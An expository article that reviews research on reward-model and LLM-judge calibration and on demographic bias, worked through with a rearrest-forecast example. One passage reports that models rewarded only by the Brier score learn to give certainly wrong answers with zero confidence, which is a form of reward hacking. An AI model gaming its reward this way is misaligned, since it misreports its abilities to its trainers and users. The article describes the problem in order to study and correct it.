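A difference in raw scores between two nearly identical prompts is still worth investigating, since the same network produced both. The difference could do harm if a developer kept only the training examples that scored above a fixed cutoff, but it often has no effect on the chatbot in training. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, and Demir and colleagues point out that this cancels any shift in score that all those answers share. It doesn't cancel changes in how the answers rank against each other. An edit test of a reward model should therefore compare the score gaps between answers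 rather than the raw scores.

### Preference, correctness and expected score

A developer can try to calibrate an evaluator to the probability that raters prefer an answer, the probability that the answer is correct, or the answer's expected score under a proper scoring rule. The table shows which answers score highest under each target in the rearrest example, assuming that most raters think sex should make no difference.

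| Target | Records needed to check it | Best answer for the man | Best answer for the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference between forecasts | Raters' choices | "20%" | "20%" |
| Correctness of a yes-or-no answer | Outcomes | "No" | "No" |
| Expected score of a forecast | Outcomes | "30%" | "10%" |

A reward model is calibrated to raters' preferences if, among all pairs where it gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred, raters choose that answer 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured this for reward models on a standard benchmark. The better-calibrated models were usually better at picking the right answer.

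In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges to state the share of raters who would prefer the second of two answers. Where they had just one rating for each pair, they rewarded the judge with 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated share and *y* is 1 if the rater preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise. Training raised a Gemma 2 9B judge's agreement with the majority from 78% of pairs to 87% and reduced its average calibration error from 12 percentage points to 9. The ratings came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen characters, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn a distribution of preferences, but not that it has learned the preferences of real people.

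A reward model can be perfectly calibrated to its raters and still reward less accurate answers. Suppose 70% of raters who see the woman's version prefer "20%" to "10%" because they object to using her sex. The experiments on surgeons and pilots showed that people do criticise such inferences, including ones they make themselves. A calibrated Bradley–Terry model must then score "20%" higher by log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points. The model predicts its raters correctly, but it trains a chatbot to double its estimate of the woman's risk, and collecting more ratings from the same people would not fix this.

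Raters may also dislike uncertainty of any kind. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. This is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because a hedge is vaguer than a probability, but a reward model with this bias might well score "No, he won't be rearrested" above "30%".

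The probability of being correct is a better target for questions with a definite answer, and it has a common scale. A judge's estimate that an answer has an 80% chance of being right should mean the same under every prompt. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used such a probability to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 marked answers from other models, then had it score new answers without the answer key. The small model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the rewards came from the answer key. With random rewards, it rose by less than a percentage point.

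Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, but these controls make it hard to attribute the gain to anything except the judge's scores. The judge was less well calibrated on difficult problems. When they trained the model only on problems it had mostly failed before, the judge gave the model's answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns more generally against measuring a judge's errors on one model's answers and assuming they are the same for another's. In a case study with biology questions, this assumption made the more accurate of two models look worse.

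For the rearrest question, "No" is the reply most likely to be correct in both versions, since it is right for 70% of the men and 90% of the women. A judge whose scores are calibrated within both groups must therefore score "No" differently in the two versions, even though it is the best reply in both. A forecast of "30%" has to be graded with a scoring rule instead of correctness, because no single outcome can prove it right or wrong.

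### Whose preferences the judge predicts

Li and colleagues define their target as the chance that a randomly chosen member of a population prefers an answer, so the target depends on which population they choose. Groups of raters can have different base rates, just as groups of defendants can. If 80% of one group and 40% of an equally large second group prefer an answer, a judge that outputs 60% is calibrated to the combined population but off by 20 percentage points for each group.

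Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, examined whose judgements language models reproduce when they rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text is. They compared 23 models with 971 human raters of known gender, age, race and education. For each text, they scored how closely the model's probabilities for the five points on the rating scale matched each group's ratings, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

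When not told whose view to take, the models matched white raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than others. The average gap between white and Black raters was 0.089 for models not trained to follow instructions and 0.047 for models that were. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

Telling the judge whose view to take does not reliably correct this. In models without instruction training, adding a demographic profile to the prompt improved the match with every group. In instruction-trained models, which people normally use as judges, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Asking these models to answer as a Black rater reduced their match with Black raters by 0.033 overall and 0.074 for offensiveness.

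Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the losses to stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored texts as 0.052 more offensive than raters in general did, but a Black rater's profile raised the instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the overall average, yet a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have overestimated how offensive women would find the texts.

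*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores with answers to US opinion surveys, using only differences between scores for the same question. The scores most closely matched the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Ranking the groups by how well they matched gave a fairly similar order for all seven models, which suggests a common source, such as similar training data. The surveys asked about politics and personal values, so the results don't contradict those of Occhipinti and colleagues, but a developer can't assume that either pattern holds for a new model or task.

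Whether a comment is offensive depends at least partly on whom it offends, so a judge of offensiveness needs to represent somebody's view. The rearrest rate, however, is the same whoever rates the forecast. A more representative panel would make a reward model fairer to the raters, but it would not make a forecast of "20%" accurate for the woman.

### An invariant score or an invariant standard

Suppose a developer rewards forecasts with the negative Brier score, so that a smaller loss earns a higher reward. Part of the expected loss is unavoidable because the outcome is uncertain. The rest, called regret, is (*f* − *q*)² for a forecast *f* when the true rate is *q*.

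| Answer | Expected loss, man | Regret, man | Expected loss, woman | Regret, woman | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10%" | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.17 |
| "20%" | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| "30%" | 0.21 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The answer "20%" has an expected loss of 0.22 for the man and 0.10 for the woman. His is larger because rearrest is harder to predict at a rate of 30% than at 10%. Even the best answers have losses of 0.21 and 0.09, so the regret is 0.01 in both cases. Moving from losses to regrets subtracts the same constant from every answer under a given prompt, which doesn't change the preference probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model.

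The man's expected loss can't go below 0.21, so a developer who wanted equal average scores for forecasts about men and women would have to make the woman's forecast worse, for example by telling her that her risk is about 45%.

An *invariant score* gives each answer the same reward in both versions of the prompt. It ranks the answers in the same order for the man and the woman, so it can't prefer "30%" for him and "10%" for her. One way to build such a score is to average the rewards from the two versions. The last column of the table shows that the blind forecast of 20% then scores highest. Demir and colleagues tested such a method, which they call reward symmetrization, but only on pairs of prompts where they had judged the person's race or gender irrelevant. On the rearrest question, this method would train a chatbot to ignore sex, which would make its forecasts less accurate by the amount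 calculated earlier.

An *invariant standard* applies the same rule to everyone and lets the scores differ when the facts do. The Brier rule, for example, uses only the forecast and the outcome, not the person's sex. A forecast of "20%" earns −0.64 if police rearrest the person and −0.04 if they don't, for men and women alike. In the two prompts, the same rule gives the highest expected score to "30%" for the man and "10%" for the woman.

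The two kinds of invariance coincide when the rest of the text contains all the facts needed to apply the standard, as it does for a proof. They differ for the reply about draft registration, because its truth depends on the citizen's sex.

This suggests a better edit test for judges of forecasts. A tester can write the outcome into the judge's prompt, ask for the Brier score of a forecast, and then change the person's sex. The score should stay the same, because it depends only on the forecast and the outcome. If the judge has to grade the forecast before the outcome is known, it must estimate the expected score, and the person's sex is then relevant evidence.

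Applying one standard to everyone still requires choosing the standard. Under log loss, the regret for "20%" is 0.041 bits for the man and 0.053 for the woman, so overstating her risk is penalized more than understating his by the same number of points. Under both rules, reporting the true rate still earns the best expected reward.

### Scoring rules as training rewards

A developer who rewards forecasts with a proper scoring rule doesn't need to know the true rates. Suppose police rearrest three of ten men with the record in the example. A forecast of 10% has a loss of 0.01 for each of the seven men who aren't rearrested and 0.81 for each of the three who are, for a total of 2.5. A forecast of 30% has losses of 0.09 and 0.49, for a total of 2.1. Over many cases, the training therefore favours the right forecast, though it often favours the wrong one in a single case.

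In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B in this way on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes the researchers knew but the model did not. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and the training algorithm reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. Because forecasts are compared only with others for the same question, those for hard questions aren't at a disadvantage.

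They repeated the training with five proper scoring rules and tested the results on 965 new questions. The table shows three of the rules. The Beta(8,8) rule gives most weight to errors near 50%.

| Reward | Brier score | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 points |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 points |
| Log | 0.165 | 4.3 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 points |

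All the rules reward honest probabilities in theory, but Beta(8,8), which concentrates on the middle of the scale, left most of the calibration error. The outcome occurred in only 28.5% of the test questions, so many of the probabilities that mattered were well below 50%. The table's figures come from one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training only for the Brier and log rewards, so the weaker result for Beta(8,8) may partly be due to chance. *AlphaBet* (2026) also uses the negative Brier score as its main reward, to train agents that update their forecasts over several dates.

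A scoring rule can reward wrong answers when the model chooses the answer that its probability describes. Suppose a model answers a mathematics question and states its confidence in its answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, its expected Brier reward is −*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 0 or 1, so the model can earn the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

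Models trained on the Brier score alone can learn to give wrong answers with low confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports tests in which such models got fewer than 2% of their answers right, with an average calibration error below one percentage point.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer. An honest model's expected reward becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, its chance of being right. They prove that this works for the Brier score but not for log loss, whose penalties have no upper limit. In an experiment with questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, ordinary training on correctness gave 63.0% accuracy and an average calibration error of 37 percentage points. With the combined reward,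 accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 3 percentage points.

The extra point is unnecessary for rearrest forecasts because the user has already fixed the event, so the model can't substitute an easier one. These forecasts still require outcomes for real men and women, and none of these experiments checked calibration within demographic groups.

### Multicalibration

A developer can also correct a judge after training. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within many possibly overlapping groups at once. A forecaster might have to be calibrated for women, for people under 25, and for women under 25.

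*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to judges that compare two answers. Here a group is a set of comparisons, such as those in which the first answer is longer. Let *f*(*X*) be the judge's stated probability that a human prefers the first answer in comparison *X*, and let *Y* be 1 if the human does and 0 otherwise. For every group *g* and every band of probabilities *I*, such as 60% to 70%, the method requires

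|E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*)) · *g*(*X*) · 1{*f*(*X*) in *I*}]| ≤ *α τ*.

Here *g*(*X*) is 1 for comparisons in the group and 0 for others, and the last factor is 1 for comparisons in the band and 0 for others. The tolerance is *α*, and *τ* adjusts for how much that group's results would vary by chance. A judge that overrates long answers breaks this condition because its probabilities are too high whenever the first answer is the longer one.

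CaLLM starts with the judge's original probabilities and a set of human choices. It converts each pair of answers into a list of numbers that summarises how they differ. An algorithm then uses these numbers to find groups of comparisons in which the judge is consistently overconfident or underconfident, and adjusts the probabilities.

The method provably limits the error in any group whose pattern of errors can be recovered from those numbers, even if the developer never names the group. If the developer names it, the limit on the average error within a band is *α τ* divided by the share of comparisons in both the group and the band. The guarantee is therefore weaker for rare groups, as it was for accurate training.

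In tests on five sets of human preferences, CaLLM typically reduced calibration errors linked to answer order by about 64%, to answer length by 60%, and to whether an answer came from the judge's own family of models by 46%. The best figures for the rival methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Naming the groups reduced the errors further. The judge's accuracy in predicting human choices also rose, by 4.6 percentage points on average.

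These tests didn't include race or sex. Even if they had, a good result wouldn't have shown that the judge passes the swap test, which compares its answers to two versions of one case. Multicalibration compares the judge's probabilities with what happened in each group. The blind forecast of rearrest passes the swap test but isn't multicalibrated for men and women, while the accurate forecasts are multicalibrated but fail the swap test.

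Multicalibration also leaves the developer's choice of target unchanged. CaLLM learns from human preferences, so if raters gave lower ratings to forecasts that differ by sex, CaLLM would help the judge predict those lower ratings more accurately. To correct forecasts of rearrest, a developer would have to give the algorithm arrest records instead of ratings.

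## Measured demographic sensitivity and attempts to train it away

A developer can test how demographic words affect a reward model's scores by changing those words in the answer or in the prompt. In the answer, they often describe its author, whose demographics should normally not affect the score, just as the name on a student's proof should not affect the grade. In the prompt, they may describe the person a forecast is about, and then how they should affect the score depends on the question.

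### Adding "I am a woman" to an answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public datasets of human preferences, including votes on advice in Reddit forums. Each model compared two answers to the same question. The researchers put short sentences such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" in front of answers.

One test compared answers that were identical except for a prefix such as "I am a woman", so a model with no preference would choose each answer half the time. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum chose "I am a woman" over no prefix in 98.8% of cases, and over "I am a man" in 90.5%. It chose "I am black" over "I am white" in 79.4%. The preference is consistent but not necessarily strong, because even a tiny difference in score decides each comparison.

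Kumar and colleagues added the prefixes to pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, to test whether the prefixes could outweigh the quality of an answer. The table shows how often the same model picked the answer people had preferred.

| Prefix on the preferred answer | Prefix on the other answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79.1% |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a woman" | 79.0% |
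| "I am a woman" | None | 88.0% |
| None | "I am a woman" | 61.1% |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | 84.9% |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | 69.9% |

The prefix is harmless when both answers have it, but it can change the result when only one does. On a human resources forum, putting "I am a man" on the preferred answer and "I am a woman" on the other cut accuracy to 47.1%, worse than guessing.

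The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on the Reddit forums favoured women over men and, less consistently, Black people over white people. Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, where the answers are machine-written, scored answers without a prefix at least as high as any others and tended to favour "I am white" over "I am black". The underlying language models varied widely in which prefixes they favoured before this training, but those trained on the Reddit data ended up with similar preferences, so the data seem to be the main source of the bias.

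Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding three copies of each training pair with random prefixes, keeping the original human preference labels. This nearly removed the preference between "man" and "woman" and had little effect on ordinary accuracy. Training with race prefixes also made the model less sensitive to gender prefixes.

In the rearrest example, a prefix before the forecast "10%" would describe the forecaster, whose sex has no bearing on whether the forecast is right, so training a judge to ignore the prefix should do no harm. But since the effect spread from race to gender, a developer should check that the judge hasn't also become less responsive to the prisoner's sex. Kumar and colleagues measured how well the models predicted people's choices but didn't check calibration.

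### The same answer under two prompts

In October 2026, Demir and colleagues published a test that keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. They used 1,737 pairs of prompts in which the person's race or gender should make no difference, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. The researchers analysed only answers that fit both versions without rewording.

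| Answers written for | Change in score when the prompt says "white" instead of "black", or "male" instead of "female" |
|---|---|
| White prompts | +0.331 |
| Black prompts | +0.153 |
| Male prompts | +0.379 |
| Female prompts | +0.088 |

All four numbers are positive, so even answers written for Black users scored higher when the prompt described the user as white.

The race results combine two effects. Answers written for white prompts gain 0.331 under the white prompt, and those written for Black prompts gain 0.153. The average, 0.242, is a constant shift in favour of the white prompt. Half the difference, 0.089, is a bonus that answers get under the prompt they were written for. For gender, the shift is about 0.23 and the bonus about 0.15.

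The constant shift is larger but matters less, because it cancels out when GRPO compares answers to the same prompt.

The bonus does not cancel out when two answers are compared. The score gap between answers written for white users and those written for Black users is 0.178 points wider under the white prompt than under the Black one. If two such answers tied under the Black prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the one written for a white user a 54% chance of being preferred under the white prompt. The equivalent figure for gender is 57%.

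These effects are small, but training can amplify them. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's answers to the two versions had diverged, and the reward model scored each group's answers higher under that group's prompt. In one example from a related training run, the model described a "female change management executive" as someone who specialises in gender inclusion, but gave a general description of the job for the male version.

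Giving tailored answers extra reward is a fault here only because the prompts were chosen so that the group is irrelevant. Suppose the reward in the rearrest example is the negative of the expected Brier score.

| Forecast | Reward, man | Reward, woman | Man minus woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30%" | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| "10%" | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.16 |

The same calculation gives a constant shift of 0.12 in the woman's favour, because her outcome is easier to predict. It also gives a bonus of 0.04 to the forecast that matches the person's sex. A perfectly accurate reward model would therefore show both effects. A tester needs to know whether the group is relevant before treating either effect as bias.

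### A fairness benchmark without demographic edits

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of group fairness in reward models. Its groups are eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science, which the researchers treat as occupational groups. They collected 2,000 papers for each field. The prompt asks for an abstract to go with a paper's title, and the reward model scores the real abstract. The researchers define a fair model as one that gives every field the same average score.

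All eight reward models failed, with statistically significant differences between fields. But each field has its own prompts, so the benchmark doesn't test edits. Song and colleagues chose this design because people from different groups often ask different questions and rarely mention their group. Their concern is reasonable, but we can't learn anything about race or sex from the results.

The comparison also requires a common scale, which reward scores lack. The researchers divide the largest gap between fields by the model's average score. Adding the same number to every score would change this percentage without changing the ranking of answers. Nemotron-4-340B was the second fairest of the eight models by this measure but the second least fair by the F-statistic, which compares the differences between fields with the variation within them and isn't affected by such an addition. The researchers'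 conclusion that better reward models are also fairer is therefore weakly supported.

### Income forecasts from census data

Census surveys can supply the real outcomes needed to check calibration by group. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* describes a test of 17 language models on answers to a large US survey. In the main task, a model read ten facts about a person, including race, and estimated the chance that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The test covered 160,000 people whose incomes were known.

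When researchers read off the probabilities the models gave to two options, the average calibration error ranged from 14 to 63 percentage points. Asking for a number instead usually reduced the error for models trained to follow instructions. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 24 points to 5. A conventional statistical model trained on 1.5 million survey records had an error close to zero.

Two of the models, the instruction-trained versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, were especially poorly calibrated by race. On average, Mixtral scored Black people 17 points lower than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income, and Yi scored them 13 points lower. The gaps were smaller in the other models, and some models without instruction training overestimated Black people's incomes. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures don't describe current ones.

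The gaps don't show what caused the errors. A model may have reacted too strongly to the word "Black", or it may have misjudged other facts that differ between the groups, such as occupation. An edit test would help distinguish these explanations.

If overreaction is the cause, edit invariance could improve calibration within groups. Suppose the real difference between two racial groups in the chance of a high income, among otherwise similar people, is 3 percentage points, but a model's forecasts differ by 20. The model exaggerates the difference by 17 points, while a blind forecast would understate it by only 3. The most accurate forecast would still use race, but a developer who can't get the model to use it accurately may do better by removing its influence. Blind forecasts are worse than the best possible forecasts, as argued earlier, but many language models are far from the best possible.

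### Diabetes forecasts for matched patients

Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, used hospital notes to predict which patients would develop type 2 diabetes. One of their systems turns the notes into a timeline of symptoms, tests and treatments. Another has a large language model reason about the patient and a smaller one check the reasoning. They report that systems based on language models behaved inconsistently across demographic groups, even when given demographic information. The timeline system was generally fairer, although it received no explicit demographic information.

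This result is less relevant to calibration than it seems, because the researchers built the test sets by matching each patient who had diabetes with one of similar age, gender and race who didn't. About half the patients in every group therefore had diabetes, whatever the group's real rate was.

Matching is a good way to check that a system uses the notes instead of guessing from demographics, but it removes most of the difference in base rates that can make demographics useful. Suppose 12% of one group and 6% of another develop diabetes. In a matched test, both rates are about 50%, so a system that ignores the group does almost as well as one that uses it. The same system could still give the wrong probabilities to one or both groups in an ordinary clinic, as Coots and colleagues' results on diabetes suggest.

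### Fairness constraints in reward training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build fairness into the training of the reward model. Their method works as follows:

1. Label each pair of answers in the training data with a demographic group.
2. Have the reward model state the probability that people prefer the answer they actually chose, and average this probability within each group.
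3. Compare each group's average with that of a reference group, and add a penalty if the difference is above a set tolerance.
4. Alternate between adjusting the reward model to reduce its total loss and increasing the penalties for limits it still breaks.

If *L* is the usual training loss, *C* lists the amounts by which the model breaks the limits, and *λ* lists the weights of the penalties, the problem is

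min over the reward model, max over *λ* ≥ 0, of *L* + *λ* · *C*.

This version of the constraint is demographic parity. A second version aims for equal error rates. A third, which Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness, requires equal averages among people who share some permitted trait, such as age. It uses no causal model, so it differs from counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues defined it.

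In the language model experiments, they trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences grouped by social background, and used them to choose answers to BBQ questions. With the demographic parity constraint, Gemma 2 2B's bias score on the ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while its accuracy on them fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. Bias also fell in the two other models, but by less. These comparisons were with the original language models rather than with reward models trained on the same preferences without the constraint, so some of the improvement may have come from ordinary reward training.

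Choi and colleagues measured calibration only for all groups combined. In a test on census employment data, demographic parity reduced the average calibration error from 11.5 to 10.5 percentage points and the gap between the groups' average forecasts from 3.7 points to 0.7. The overall improvement doesn't guarantee that forecasts became more accurate for each group. If the groups' employment rates differed by 5 points, forecasts whose averages differed by only 0.7 could not match both rates, so they would be miscalibrated for at least one group.

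In the rearrest example, the effect depends on which probability the developer constrains. If the model forecasts rearrest directly, demographic parity rules out forecasting 30% for one group and 10% for another but allows 20% for everyone.

The constraint is much weaker in preference training. If raters chose "30%" for the man and "10%" for the woman, the reward model could satisfy demographic parity without losing accuracy by being equally confident in both choices. If they chose "20%" for both, the model could also satisfy parity, and it would reward the blind forecast. The constraint limits how much better the model can predict raters' choices for one group than for another, but it doesn't correct those choices.

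Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that a fairer reward model leads to a chatbot that is at least as fair, apart from a small error. The proof relies on the claim that larger gaps in reward produce larger gaps in how likely the chatbot is to give each answer. This is true for two answers to one prompt, but it doesn't obviously carry over to group averages, which combine many prompts. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to skip testing the finished chatbot.

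### A reward model that scores reasoning

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, judge the reasoning that leads to a decision. They leave the language model unchanged and give more weight to reasoning that their reward model scores as fair:

1. Four Llama models wrote step-by-step answers to 4,395 BBQ questions, which produced 255,000 reasoning steps.
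2. GPT-4o mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased. It called 21% of them biased.
3. The researchers trained a small model, the Fairness Reward Model, to predict these labels. It gives each step a score from 0 (biased) to 1 (unbiased).
4. For each new case, a language model writes 32 chains of reasoning, and each chain's score *r* is the average of its steps' scores.
5. Each chain votes for its final answer with a weight proportional to exp(*r* / *t*). The smaller the number *t*, the more the fairest-scoring chains dominate.

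They tested this method on the COMPAS data by having language models rate defendants as high or low risk. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, and accuracy was maintained. With a Mistral model, whose reasoning wasn't in the training data, accuracy rose by more than 10%. The gap in true positive rates was larger than under an ordinary majority vote, but the sum of the two gaps was smaller.

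One of their examples is a 21-year-old Black man with no prior charges. One chain of reasoning included a step about his demographic group's higher reoffending rates and ended in a high-risk rating. That step scored 0.41 and the whole chain 0.70. Another chain included the claim that age, race and sex are "neutral factors" in recidivism and ended in a low-risk rating. That step scored 0.97 and the whole chain 0.93.

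The higher-scoring claim is false, at least for age and sex, which help predict rearrest. A step in the same chain that scored 0.90 described the 21-year-old as a juvenile. The Fairness Reward Model learned to detect reasoning that GPT-4o mini would label as biased, but it was not trained to check whether a statement was true.

The labels contain many errors. Three of the researchers each labelled a sample of 100 steps. GPT-4o mini agreed with them on 75% of steps, while they agreed with each other on 88%. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.23 and 0.61. GPT-4o mini sometimes flagged a step just for repeating a group name from the question. It also missed implied stereotypes and accepted invented details that fitted them.

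The trained model has trouble distinguishing between mentioning a statistic and relying on it. In another COMPAS case, one chain cited higher recidivism among African Americans but rated the defendant low risk because of his limited record. A second chain relied more on his demographics and rated him high risk. The two chains received almost identical scores, 0.744 and 0.745.

Hall and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate calibration within groups. The smaller gap in false positives does not show that the scores are calibrated within groups, because a calibrated score usually has unequal error rates when base rates differ.

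The method could make the rearrest forecast worse. Suppose a language model writes 32 chains about the woman, of which 24 take her sex into account and answer "10%", and eight ignore it and answer "20%". Suppose also that steps citing rearrest rates by sex score as low as the step citing race did, so that chains using her sex score 0.70 and the others score 0.93. With *t* = 0.2, the value used for the Llama models, each chain that ignores sex has about 3.2 times the weight of one that uses it. The eight chains then have a combined weight of 25.6 against 24, so the answer is "20%", whereas a simple majority would have given the correct forecast of "10%". For Mistral, the researchers set *t* to 0.01, at which the same difference in scores would give a higher-scoring chain nearly all the weight.

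Testing the accuracy of high-risk and low-risk ratings might not reveal this, because the woman's best rating is "low risk" whether her forecast is 10% or 20%.

A parole board that isn't allowed to consider race or sex might want to discount reasoning based on them when it decides whom to release. But if the board also wants an accurate forecast, it should get a separate one that doesn't discount this reasoning.

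### Matching rewards across paired prompts

Demir and colleagues try to limit their training method to prompts where the person's group is irrelevant. An AI model labelled their pairs of prompts under a policy developed with domain experts. It labelled 1,737 pairs, the ones used in the test above, as needing the same response, 379 as needing different responses, and 466 as suitable for either. Under the policy, a pair needs different responses if the attribute changes a health or risk assessment, so the rearrest question should be exempt from the training.

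For the pairs that need the same response, the model being trained writes 16 answers to each version. The simplest form of the method adds a penalty equal to half the squared difference between the two versions' average rewards. However, the two versions are different prompts, and rewards for different prompts have no common scale, so the averages may differ for that reason alone.

A better form compares both sets of answers under one prompt. Take a male prompt *x* with answers *y*, and a female prompt *x′* with answers *y′*. Software changes words such as "she" to "he" in the answers to the female prompt, and the reward model scores them under the male prompt alongside the original male answers. The same happens in the other direction. The penalty is

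½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, swap(*y′*))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x′*, *y′*)] − E[*r*(*x′*, swap(*y*))])²,

where *r* is the reward and "swap" changes the demographic words. A constant added to every reward under one prompt now cancels. During training, an answer loses reward if it makes the gap wider and gains if it makes it narrower.

The researchers began with a small model fine-tuned on conversations without reference to people. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but also more sensitive to race and gender. The second form of matching made it about as helpful as ordinary training did, and AI judges rated its answers as more consistent in substance and tone. The judges' agreement was only fair, at 0.26 on a scale that corrects for chance. No method restored the model's original level of invariance.

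To test whether the effect stayed within the intended prompts, they also trained on a mixture of pairs and applied matching only where the group was irrelevant. The AI judges rated responses on the exempt pairs about as good as before, but rated them worse after ordinary training. On Wang and colleagues' questions that require distinguishing between groups, however, the model trained with matching gave fewer correct answers than the one with ordinary training. Matching thus seems to have discouraged some correct distinctions on prompts where it wasn't meant to apply. The model trained with matching also had just as large a gap on Tamkin and colleagues' decision questions as the one with ordinary training.

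If the label were wrong and the method applied to the rearrest question, it would push the two forecasts together. With the negative Brier score as the reward, "30%" scores 0.04 higher than "10%" under the man's prompt and 0.04 lower under the woman's. The method penalises both gaps, which disappear if the model gives the same forecast for both people. The simpler form would penalise two correct forecasts even more, because their average rewards differ by 0.12 and only a worse forecast for the woman could close that gap.

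The method therefore relies mostly on the labels to protect accurate forecasts, and Demir and colleagues accept that some labels are contestable. They didn't measure calibration on any prompts, exempt or not. A developer who uses their method could check it by comparing the model's rearrest forecasts, before and after training, with the actual rearrest rates of men and women who have the same records.
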